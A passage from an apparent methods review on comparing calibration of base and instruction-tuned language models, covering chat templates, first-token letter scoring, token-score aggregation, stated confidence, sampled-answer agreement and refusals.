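A researcher would report no real difference in calibration using only BoolQ, but an enormous one using only the logic puzzles. On the puzzles, they would also be comparing a model that can solve them with one that mostly can't. Reporting ECE and accuracy together for each set lets readers see whether a difference in calibration comes with a difference in accuracy.

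## Choosing the prompt and the chat template

If researchers prompt a base model and an instruct model each in its own format, differences in the results could come from the template or the tuning. Using the same raw text for both keeps the input constant, but it tests the instruct model outside the format it learned in SFT.

Neither using the chat template nor leaving it out is clearly right. *LLM DNA* (2025) uses models' outputs to infer which models are related. Leaving out the template raised the method's accuracy by 1 to 3%, and the paper recommends raw text as the fairer way to compare chat models with base models. That argument is good when the question is what tuning did to the weights, but weaker when the question is how well calibrated the model is for its users, who normally use it with the template. Raw text can also make a model fail outright. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*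 (2024), where models answered questions from retrieved documents, Llama 3's instruct model without its template produced random text when the prompt held fewer than four documents.

### One question in two formats

Here is a multiple-choice question as a raw prompt:

```
Question: Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Argon
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

In a base model's training documents, a letter nearly always follows a line like the prompt's last line, so the model puts most of its probability on the four answer letters. The chat template places the question between markers that open and close the user's turn, then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model now has to predict the first word of a reply, and replies often begin with "Sure" or "The answer".

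Researchers usually ignore those other words and rescale the probabilities of the four letters so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.35, and the four letters a total of 0.05, of which B has 0.04. After rescaling, the model's confidence in B is 0.80, though it would have started its reply with "B" only 4% of the time. The letter A is also an English word, so a reply that starts "A possible answer is" counts towards option A.

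In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's most probable first token was a valid answer letter. With the chat template, this happened on only 9.5% of MMLU questions for Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7% for Phi-4 and 85.9% for Qwen2 7B. They then prefilled the reply, writing its opening words ("Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:") and letting the model continue. Llama's figure rose to 99.3%, but Phi-4's reached only 41.2%, so prefilling isn't a complete fix. Llama's accuracy, scored on the letters alone, rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, and its adaptive calibration error, a relative of ECE, fell from 0.206 to 0.129. A few words at the start of the reply could therefore shift a comparison with a base model by several points.

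### When the first token and the written answer disagree

The letter with the highest first-token probability may not be the answer the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, had six instruct models answer MMLU questions and used a trained classifier to extract the choice from each written reply. The written choice differed from the first-token choice on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama 2 7B Chat, although the prompt asked for a single letter. Llama's accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a wider accuracy gap for Gemma 7B's instruct model, 50.8% against 30.2%.

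On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B Chat reached 66.2%, partly because the model refused to answer many of them. It also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, although its first-token probabilities still produced a letter for each one.

These models are old, and the mismatch shrank with size, to 13.2% on MMLU for the 70B version of Llama 2. But it still biases comparisons with base models, which don't tend to open with "Sure". First-token scoring underrates the instruct model's accuracy and, if the rescaled letter probabilities stay high for the chosen answer, overstates the calibration damage from tuning.

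### Examples, option order and wording

Few-shot examples, which are worked examples included in the prompt, are the usual way to get a base model to answer in the right format. They also help chat models do this. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2024) found that chat models open with "Sure!" less often when the prompt includes examples, and suggests that examples may mainly teach the format of the reply. If so, leaving them out puts the model that is less likely to use the right format without them at a disadvantage.

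Examples in the prompt can also bias the answer. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B Chat a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", its first token favoured C on about 85% of survey questions, compared with 32% when the prompt had an instruction but no example. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options. The examples in few-shot prompts should therefore use each letter about equally often.

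Option order has a smaller effect, at least on averages. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), the base model Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.50 points on MMLU with the original order and 0.56 averaged over other orders. But moving the options before the question lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 48.0% and raised ECE to 2.74. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options of each survey question ten times and found that the written answers were more consistent than the first tokens in five of their six models.

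The largest surprise in *Mind the Gap* concerns a single space. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat "B" and "B with a space before it" as different tokens. A researcher can end the prompt with "Answer:" and score the letters with a space attached, or put the space in the prompt and score the bare letters. Published work does both. The choice changes the calibration gap between a base model and its instruct version:

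| Model pair | Extra ECE of the instruct model, bare letter | Extra ECE, letter with space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.9 points | 18.6 points |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 11.4 points | 11.5 points |

The instruct model is worse calibrated in all eight cases, but the gap doubles for Llama 3.1 8B. Scoring the letter with its space mostly helps the base models, whose calibration errors are already small.

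Researchers disagree more about how much the wording of a question matters. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven instruct models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates when they scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options. When another language model judged the written replies instead, the standard deviation across templates dropped from 0.28 to 0.005. This suggests that accuracy is less sensitive to wording than it appeared, but the instability still affects calibration studies that take confidence from the same option probabilities.

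Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested the effect of paraphrasing questions on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets. They sampled 12 answers per question and treated the spread in meaning among them as the model's uncertainty. They use "calibration" to mean an AUROC, which measures how well low uncertainty picks out the correct answers. In one condition, all 12 answers came from a single wording of the question. In another, they came from six paraphrases, with two answers each.

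| Question set and wordings | Base AUROC | Chat AUROC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one wording | 87.5 | 79.2 | 8.3 |
| TriviaQA, six wordings | 88.1 | 83.6 | 4.5 |
| Natural Questions, one wording | 77.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |
| Natural Questions, six wordings | 77.9 | 73.1 | 4.8 |

Paraphrasing had almost no effect on the base model but closed about half the gap for the chat model. A plausible explanation is that the chat model repeats the same answer when the wording is fixed, which looks like certainty, but changes its answer when the wording changes. These results come from one small model from 2023.

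### Separating the template from the tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran each base model with raw text and each instruct model both with and without its chat template. On average, tuning increased ECE by 13.1 points and the template added another 2.7, but these increases differed greatly among the six pairs.

| Model | Base, raw text | Instruct, raw text | Instruct, template |
|---|---|---|---|
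| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |

Tuning and the template worsened the results about equally in Llama 3.1 8B, while nearly all of the decline in Qwen3 4B came from tuning. Across the six pairs, the tuning effect ranged from 2.2 to 32.2 points, and its average would be 9.3 points without Gemma 3 4B, the most extreme model. The template effect varied less, from 0.2 to 4.9 points.

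Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues never state how many questions they used, but it was evidently 285, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, since 15 of the 18 accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.7 points, and the template's average accuracy gain of 1.1 points amounts to about three questions. The tuning effect is mostly too large for this to matter. The agreement among the six models is better evidence for the template effect than its size in any one model.

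The template condition also changes the prompt's wording, from an introduction to "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" to an instruction to answer the question. However, the assistant's turn already opens with "Answer:", a short prefill, so competition from words like "Sure" is unlikely to explain much of the 2.7 points.

The fourth condition, a base model with the template, is missing. Without it, nobody can tell whether the template disturbs every model or only tuned ones, which is what statisticians call an interaction. It also leaves the effect of tuning uncertain. Measured inside the template, that effect would be

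$$15.8 - \big[\text{ECE}(\text{base, template}) - \text{ECE}(\text{base, raw})\big]$$

in percentage points, where 15.8 is the total of the two steps. If the template did nothing to base models, tuning would account for all 15.8 points. If it raised their ECE by 10 points, tuning would account for 5.8.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) ran the fourth condition on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, though it measured preference ranking and not calibration. For each of 5,120 pairs of responses, it checked whether the model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the response marked as better. The instruct model did so more often than the base model at every size, both with raw text and with the chat template. At 7B, adding the template raised the average margin between the two responses from 0.20 to 0.22 in the base model and from 0.35 to 0.69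 in the instruct model. The apparent effect of tuning was therefore 0.15 with raw text and 0.47 with the template, a large interaction between tuning and template. Whether calibration behaves the same way is an open question, and Qwen's base models may be unusually familiar with chat-like text.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the three conditions with methods that ask for confidence explicitly. Under P(True), the model judges whether a given answer is true, and its probability for "true" is the confidence. In the second method, the model states a percentage, and in the third, it picks a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Instruct models remained worse calibrated than base models for every pair and every method, with and without the template. The template no longer had a consistent effect. Under P(True), it lowered ECE in three of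 the six models (Llama 3.1 8B and both sizes of Qwen3) and raised it in the other three.

They then tested whether it matters who gave the answer. The model saw a question with one of its four options given as the answer, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They tested all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. The table shows how much higher ECE and average confidence were when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's message.

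| Method | Extra ECE | Extra confidence |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 9.8 points | 15.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 17.9 points | 18.1 points |
| Stated phrase | 26.1 points | 26.8 points |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias. It is the opposite of what models' tendency to agree too readily with users would suggest. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. Depending on the method, it added up to 198% to 315% for the assistant's answers and 135% to 243% for the user's. The bias also appeared in open-ended questions and in GPT-5.2, where the extra ECE was 7.7, 8.7 and 11.3 points.

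The wording may account for some of this. In the prompts for a percentage or a phrase, the assistant version uses "your answer" and the user version uses "the answer". The opening instruction differs too, and the assistant version has an extra turn. A cleaner test would keep "the answer" in both and move only the turn boundary.

Templates also change what models say about themselves, which matters when confidence is measured by asking the model to state it. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight pairs of base and instruct models under the same three conditions, using prompts that invite a model to describe itself. Base models denied or limited their own experience or abilities in 12% of replies, instruct models without the template in 36%, and instruct models with it in 53%. Tuning accounted for 24 points of this 41-point increase and the template for 17, a much larger share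 than the template has in the letter-probability results. Maczan didn't measure confidence, but a template that makes a model disclaim more could easily change how confident it says it is.

### A template can lower accuracy

The small gain in accuracy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw depends on their setup, in which the model only has to supply a letter. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) asked six models for written answers to 200 maths questions, with a limit of 50 tokens per answer. The chat template lowered accuracy in all six. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points in Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 1% in Qwen3-32B.

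Even without the template, Qwen3-32B often began to reason and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. On the hardest questions, raising the limit from 50 to 1,024 tokens took its accuracy from 5.6% to 37.0%. The token limit, rather than a loss of mathematical ability, probably also explains why accuracy collapsed with the template, although Westerhoff and colleagues didn't test longer limits there. A calibration study with this setup would give badly misleading results. If the model's confidence stayed at 0.9 while its measured accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.01, its overconfidence would grow from 50 to 89 percentage points, entirely because of the token limit.

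### Running the whole grid

The best response to the dilemma is to run every feasible combination of model and format, report the spread of the results, and call a difference robust only if its sign is the same throughout. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) credits Sclar and colleagues with calling in 2024 for the use of more than one format, after they found that formatting alone could change accuracy by large amounts.

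The table uses data from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues to show the rule's effect. It gives the instruct model's ECE minus the base model's for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The base model is always prompted with raw text.

| Confidence taken from | No template | Template, assistant's answer | Template, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probability | +5.1 | +10.0 | not applicable |
| P(True) | +8.9 | +4.2 | −3.0 |
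| Stated percentage | +30.1 | +16.5 | +8.9 |
| Stated phrase | +6.1 | +12.5 | −11.0 |

A paper could report almost any of these results as the effect of instruction tuning. The letter probabilities pass the test in all six pairs, as far as we can tell with one condition missing. The other methods pass only when the answer comes from the assistant or the prompt has no template. When the answer comes from the user, the instruct model has the lower ECE in two of the six pairs with P(True), two with percentages and five with phrases. The user version is arguably the closer match to the base model's task, since the base model also judges an answer without being told that the answer is its own, though this may be an odd way to use a chat model.

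The rule is strict, and with enough formats one will reverse a small difference by chance. A reversal of 3 points on 285 questions may be due to chance alone. It helps to fix the list of formats before seeing any results and to put a confidence interval on each one. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) offers a reasonable starting list: a plain instruction, the same instruction in a different order, three worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and no instruction at all. The request for reasoning changes more than the format, so it belongs in a separate comparison. Testing the other four formats on two models, with and without the template, makes 16 runs, which take little compute when each answer needs only one token.

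The wording of the question, the treatment of the space before the letter, and the words that open the reply should stay the same in every run. If the reply opens with "Answer:" in both the plain prompt and the chat template, the same text comes immediately before the letter for both models. The researcher should also record the total probability of the four letters before rescaling. If that total is 95% for the base model and 5% for the instruct model, the two confidence scores don't mean the same thing, even if the prompts are similar.

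## Choosing how confidence is read

After fixing the prompt, a researcher has five common ways to turn the model's output into a confidence score: take the probability of an option letter, take the probability of the answer's text, ask the model whether an answer is true, ask it for a number, or sample several answers and count how many agree. These methods estimate different quantities, and tuning can change one without changing another.

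### Letters and answer text

For a multiple-choice question with option letters $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$, the confidence is the rescaled probability of the most probable letter:

$$c = \frac{\max_k p(\ell_k)}{\sum_{j} p(\ell_j)}$$

This favours base models, because pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for single tokens and because tuned models often open their replies with other words.

The method can also fail completely. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) first tried it on BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter biomedical model, using the letters A to E for five classes of sentence. In five of nine set-ups, the model gave all 2,000 sentences the same letter. They didn't establish why, and switched to scoring the class names.

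To score an answer's text, the researcher feeds the model each candidate answer and records the probability of every token in it. A candidate with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ can then get one of three scores:

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_{<t}), \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{T}, \qquad s_{\text{min}} = \min_t \log P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_{<t})$$

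Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the confidence in each candidate. With the summed score, this confidence is the probability that the model writes that candidate, given that it writes one of the candidates. The averaged score doesn't have this interpretation, but researchers use it because long answers otherwise tend to score lower just for containing more tokens.

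The choice of confidence measure can change which answer scores highest. Suppose the candidates are "polar bear", with two tokens of probability 0.4 and 0.5, and "hippopotamus", with four tokens of probability 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The later tokens of "hippopotamus" are easy to predict once the word has begun.

| Score | polar bear | hippopotamus | Confidence in polar bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed (product of the probabilities) | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.58 |
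| Averaged (geometric mean) | 0.447 | 0.618 | 0.42 |
| Minimum | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.67 |

Summing gives "polar bear" and averaging gives "hippopotamus", each with confidence 0.58. The easily predicted tokens at the end of "hippopotamus" raise its average, though they add no evidence that it is the right answer.

Averaging also pulls confidence towards the middle, even when the candidates are equally long. If two four-token answers have total probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the summed score gives the more likely answer a confidence of 0.99, while the averaged score gives it 0.76. An overconfident model can therefore look much better calibrated with averaging, and a well-calibrated one can look underconfident. Tuned models tend to be more overconfident, so averaging usually favours them.

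### A ranking that reverses

Rasmussen and Qin's main experiment shows how large this effect can be. They had three versions of Mistral 7B label each of 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. The label names are three to five tokens long. Each model ran without a chat template, with two prompts and three levels of numerical precision. The table gives the results for one prompt at the highest precision.

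| Model | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, averaged | ECE, summed | ECE, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 0.270 | 0.041 |
| BioMistral | 63.2% | 63.5% | 0.117 | 0.259 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (base) | 36.1% | 30.4% | 0.159 | 0.055 |

Instruct looks more than twice as badly calibrated as BioMistral when scores are summed, but BioMistral looks six times as badly calibrated as Instruct when they are averaged. The order reversed in all six combinations of prompt and precision. It also reversed under the Brier score, so the binning of ECE didn't cause the reversal. Neither model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

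BioMistral's developers started from an older instruct model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, and continued pretraining it on biomedical papers. BioMistral and Instruct therefore do not form a lineage, and the difference between them can't be attributed to one training stage, whichever score is right.

The base model and Instruct v0.3 do form a lineage, and their ECE ranking also reverses: in all six combinations, the base model has the lower ECE with summed scores and Instruct has the lower ECE with averaged ones. On average across the six combinations, tuning appears to raise ECE from 0.116 to 0.237 with summed scores and lower it from 0.129 to 0.096 with averaged ones. A researcher could honestly report either result as the effect of instruction tuning. This reversal is weaker evidence than the one between Instruct and BioMistral, because the base model is far less accurate and some of the averaged-score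 differences are tiny (0.181 against 0.172 in one case). Instruct has the better Brier score under both methods, probably because it is more accurate.

Much of the reversal may come from the pull towards the middle. If every label had $T$ tokens, averaging would be the same as dividing the summed scores by $T$, which is a form of temperature scaling. Rasmussen and Qin found that the best divisor for the summed scores was 2.2 to 4.6 for Instruct, close to the length of the labels, but only about 1.3 to 1.7 for BioMistral. Averaging would then roughly correct Instruct and overcorrect BioMistral. They didn't fit divisors for the averaged scores, so we don't know whether the reversal would remain after that adjustment.

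Another weakness is that an automated search chose both prompts by their performance with BioMistral on 100 examples from the test data, which could have favoured BioMistral under the scoring used in the search. The study is also exploratory and covers only one task. Summed scores should still be the default for comparing training stages, with averaged scores as a check, because summed scores at least estimate a probability.

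### Is the stricter measure really stricter?

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, varied both the method of reading confidence and the measure of calibration error. They compared base and instruct versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen models on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They read confidence from the score of the option letter, the summed token scores of the option's text, or the score of its lowest-scoring token. They introduced the last method for options such as "2.2 × 10¹¹ kg" and "2.2 × 10¹⁴ kg", which share nearly all their tokens.

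With summed text, instruction tuning lowered ECE for OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. Oh and Hwang also measured static calibration error (SCE), the gap between confidence and accuracy calculated separately for each option and then averaged, so that rejected options count too. In the same three cases, SCE rose or barely changed. With the lowest-token score, SCE fell by 1% to 6% in four cases. With option letters, it rose for every model on every benchmark.

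They conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under "stricter" conditions. SCE is stricter in the sense that a model with no calibration error on any option also has none on its confident choices, since an option with confidence above one half is always the model's choice. But this doesn't make SCE a stricter way to compare two imperfect models, because one error can fall while the other rises. In this invented example, each question has four options, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters.

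| | Chosen option | Runner-up | Each of the other two | ECE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it is correct | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | | |
| Base model's confidence | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Tuned model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Tuning halved the ECE and doubled the SCE. The tuned model is therefore better for someone who only wants to know whether to trust its answer, while the base model is better for someone who needs probabilities for all the options, such as a doctor weighing several diagnoses.

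Using option letters changes the task, because the model sees all the options side by side before it chooses, so letters aren't a stricter version of answer text. Oh and Hwang also settled on letters and SCE after other combinations had given mixed results, which makes their consistent results less impressive. Still, a rise in every pair they tested is good evidence about letter probabilities, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who also counted every option, found a rise in all six of their pairs. These results don't show that the falls in ECE with summed text were mistakes.

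### Asking the model

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when it judges a given answer. It measures how well the model can check answers, which may differ from how well it can produce them. It's hard to predict which training stage this measure favours, because tuned models follow the format more easily but may too often judge answers in their own turn to be true.

Stated confidence depends on what the model has learned to write about certainty. Leng and colleagues showed that preference tuning can change this directly through the reward. A base model can also produce a number, but it has not been trained to report its own confidence.

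Neither P(True) nor stated confidence is consistently better. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), P(True) had a lower Brier score than stated confidence for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA (0.170 against 0.272), but stated confidence did better for gpt-oss-20b (0.120 against 0.244). On school maths, stated confidence did better for all three models tested. Adding three worked examples made stated confidence slightly better on maths and slightly worse on trivia.

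*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) did much to raise interest in stated confidence. Many commercial models at the time didn't give users token probabilities, so the paper tested whether asking the model for its confidence was good enough. The table shows ECE on 1,000 science questions from SciQ. For the last column, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the paper used the most probable one.

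| Model | Agreement among ten answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for several guesses helped every model on this set, perhaps because it makes the alternatives explicit. For both Claude models, asking for one guess was worse than counting agreement.

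This work mainly compared stated confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, although later papers, including Rasmussen and Qin's, often cite it as showing that stated confidence outperforms token probabilities. It shows that asking a tuned model for its confidence can make the model look better calibrated. But all five models had been through RLHF, and without a base model for comparison, the paper can't show how tuning affected stated confidence.

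*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities and found that which one did better depended on the prompt used when measuring the probabilities. Five instruct models answered questions from four datasets and stated their confidence in the same reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answers, stated confidences and grading fixed, and measured each answer's average token probability after different prompts.

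Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The AUROC of token confidence also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Stated confidence therefore ranked answers better than token probability with the bare question, but worse with the original prompt. Across the 20 model-dataset combinations, the better method changed in eight by ECE and in eight by AUROC, counting only changes too large to be sampling noise.

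The wording of the instruction mattered most. Asking for a short guess without mentioning confidence removed the AUROC advantage of stated confidence, while moving the word "Answer:" from the user's turn to the assistant's had little effect. The prompt clearly affected the comparison in fewer combinations for base models than for instruct models (11 against 19 by ECE), so an unusual prompt could distort the tuned side of a base-to-tuned comparison more. When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, the prompt never changed which method was better by AUROC.

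A model's stated confidence can vary even when the meaning of its answer stays the same. Kim and Kang found that confidence in a correct trivia answer rose by 0.114 when they wrote the answer in the dataset's standard form instead of another accepted one. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a model trained to state its confidence still gave different numbers for responses with the same meaning. Even for one fixed answer, the model gave several numbers substantial probability. Where token probabilities are available, a researcher can reduce this noise by averaging all the numbers the model might write, weighted by their probabilities, instead of recording only one.

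### Agreement in meaning

Open-ended questions have no option letters, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, the Apple study from November 2025 with the Mistral lineage, therefore measures calibration over meanings. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those that gave the same answer, using another language model to judge this where simple text matching was not enough. The confidence is the share of responses in the largest group:

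$$c(x) = \max_k \Pr_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[B(x, z) = k\big]$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ a sampled response and $B$ the function that assigns the response to a group. The model's answer is the meaning of the largest group. If that group contains 35 of the 50 responses, the confidence is 0.70.

Nothing in pretraining mentions meanings, so it isn't obvious that this number should be calibrated. The study's explanation has three steps.

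The first step is that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple change. Take all the questions on which the largest group has share $c$, and suppose its answer is correct on a fraction $a$ of them. Multiply the probability of every response in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale. In simplified form, the average loss on the correct answers changes by

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log\big(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\big) - a\tau$$

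The slope of this function at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If the confidence is 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.6, the slope is 0.1, so a small negative $\tau$ reduces the loss, and the best $\tau$ lowers the confidence to exactly 0.6. When $c = a$, no such improvement exists. The researchers prove that, in general, perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left.

The second step is the assumption that pretraining finds improvements that are easy for the network to learn. The third step concerns when this improvement is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make a "Paris" answer less likely, it has to adjust its first token. It can do this only if its internal state already predicts how often its full response will mean "Paris", but it doesn't need to predict whether Paris is correct. These two steps have only partial proofs, so the full argument remains a conjecture.

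The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It doesn't predict calibration for models that reason before answering, or for models trained by RLHF, DPO or RLVR, whose training objectives don't reward accurate probabilities.

The experiments tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Every prompt contained five worked examples. The experiments covered over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, making them by far the broadest test of the idea.

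| Model and answer style | Calibration |
|---|---|
| Base, a word or phrase | Reliably good |
| Base, a full sentence | Reliably good |
| Base, reasoning first | Poor on maths, underconfident |
| Instruct, a word or phrase | Often poor, usually overconfident |
| Instruct, a full sentence | Often poor, usually overconfident |
| Instruct, reasoning first | Poor on maths, underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones |

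When base models answered directly, their calibration error had no visible relation to their accuracy, and even models under a billion parameters were well calibrated. This makes it less likely that base models appear well calibrated only because the questions suit them.

In a further test of the mechanism, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model to predict the spread of the model's own final answers from the question alone. The add-on did badly when the models reasoned first and when the smallest model answered in sentences, and calibration was poor in the same cases. The smallest model is the more persuasive case, because a rule that base models are calibrated whenever they answer directly would not account for it.

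The base and instruct rows still differ in more than training. Base models received the examples as plain text, while instruct models received them inside their chat templates with extra formatting instructions. Comparing the SFT and DPO models in the Mistral lineage avoids most of this problem, but the study shows the harm from DPO only in plots, without exact figures. The study also tested SFT and DPO versions of Mixtral 8x7B but didn't single them out for a stage-by-stage comparison.

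The theory applies to questions like those in the training data, and SFT data may look nothing like the test questions, so the theory doesn't guarantee that SFT is harmless. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT damaged token-level calibration. The two studies therefore differ on SFT, though they also measured different things.

The study has no checkpoint that isolates the effect of RLVR. Yu and colleagues isolate it in three instruct models, which they trained on 10,000 factual questions with a reward only for correct answers. The averages below cover four question sets.

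| Starting model | ECE before RLVR | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.748 |

This comparison shows almost no average change in calibration after RLVR, although the paper describes RLVR as damaging it. In Llama, ECE fell on the dataset used for training, where accuracy rose from 19% to 31%, but rose on the other three, and these changes largely offset each other in the average. In Qwen, training barely changed accuracy, so it may have been too mild to be much of a test. The questions were also short and factual, whereas most of the worry about RLVR concerns long reasoning in maths.

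Yu and colleagues calculate confidence from semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups. With $p_k$ the share of group $k$, the formula is

$$c = \exp\Big(\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

If the groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy formula gives a confidence of 0.45, while the Apple formula gives 0.70, the share of the largest group. The entropy formula never gives a higher value than the Apple formula, so a model that is perfectly calibrated by the Apple formula will usually look underconfident by the entropy formula. ECE values from the two papers therefore aren't comparable.

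### Keeping the sampling the same

Agreement depends on the sampling settings, above all on temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. At temperature $T$, each probability $p_i$ becomes

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model has three possible one-token answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Its confidence in the top answer is 0.60 at temperature 1, 0.69 at 0.7 and 0.78 at 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, although the answer and the weights stay the same. If a researcher samples the base model at 1 and the tuned model at 0.7, the temperature difference alone can add nine points to the tuned model's overconfidence.

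The temperature has to be 1 for both models, because the samples follow the probabilities that pretraining optimised only at that setting. Settings that remove unlikely tokens should also be off. Tian and colleagues used each commercial model's default settings, which for Claude meant sampling only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70% (top-p 0.7). The GPT models had no such limit. In the three-answer example, this rule would remove the least likely answer and raise the confidence from 0.60 to 0.67. Claude's agreement scores may therefore be too high relative to those of the GPT models.

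The number of samples also matters. If two answers are equally likely, the true confidence is 0.50, but one will usually be ahead by chance, so the larger group's share averages 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with 50. This error is greatest when a model's answers are evenly split and disappears when they all agree. It can therefore make a base model with varied answers look more overconfident than it is, while hardly affecting a tuned model that repeats itself. The comparison would then understate the damage tuning does to calibration.

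### Matching the method to the question

For multiple-choice questions, letter probabilities are the natural starting point if both models put most of their probability on the letters. Summing over the tokens of the answer text gives a good second measurement because it doesn't depend on the letters. For open-ended questions, agreement among answers sampled at temperature 1 has the best theoretical support and allows for different wordings of the same answer. If token probabilities are used instead to score a model's own open-ended answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading them with the answer placed after the prompt that produced it.

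Stated confidence is still worth measuring because users see it, but it should be reported separately, with its own comparison between base and tuned models. Mixing methods can hide a real difference. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.140 by agreement and 0.068 by stated confidence. Measuring a base model by agreement and ChatGPT by stated confidence would therefore give ChatGPT an advantage of about 0.07 from the choice of method alone.

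## Handling refusals and answers that cannot be scored

When a model writes its own answers, some replies contain nothing to score. The model may decline to answer, say that it doesn't know, or run out of tokens. Coverage is the share of questions for which a model gives a scorable answer. If two checkpoints differ in coverage and the researcher drops the unscorable replies, the comparison uses different questions for each checkpoint.

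Suppose a tuned model refuses 300 of 1,000 questions. On the 700 it answers, its mean confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.75, so it looks overconfident by 0.05. The researcher then makes it answer the other 300, which it does with mean confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.25. Over all 1,000 questions,

$$\text{conf} = 0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0.77, \qquad \text{acc} = 0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.60$$

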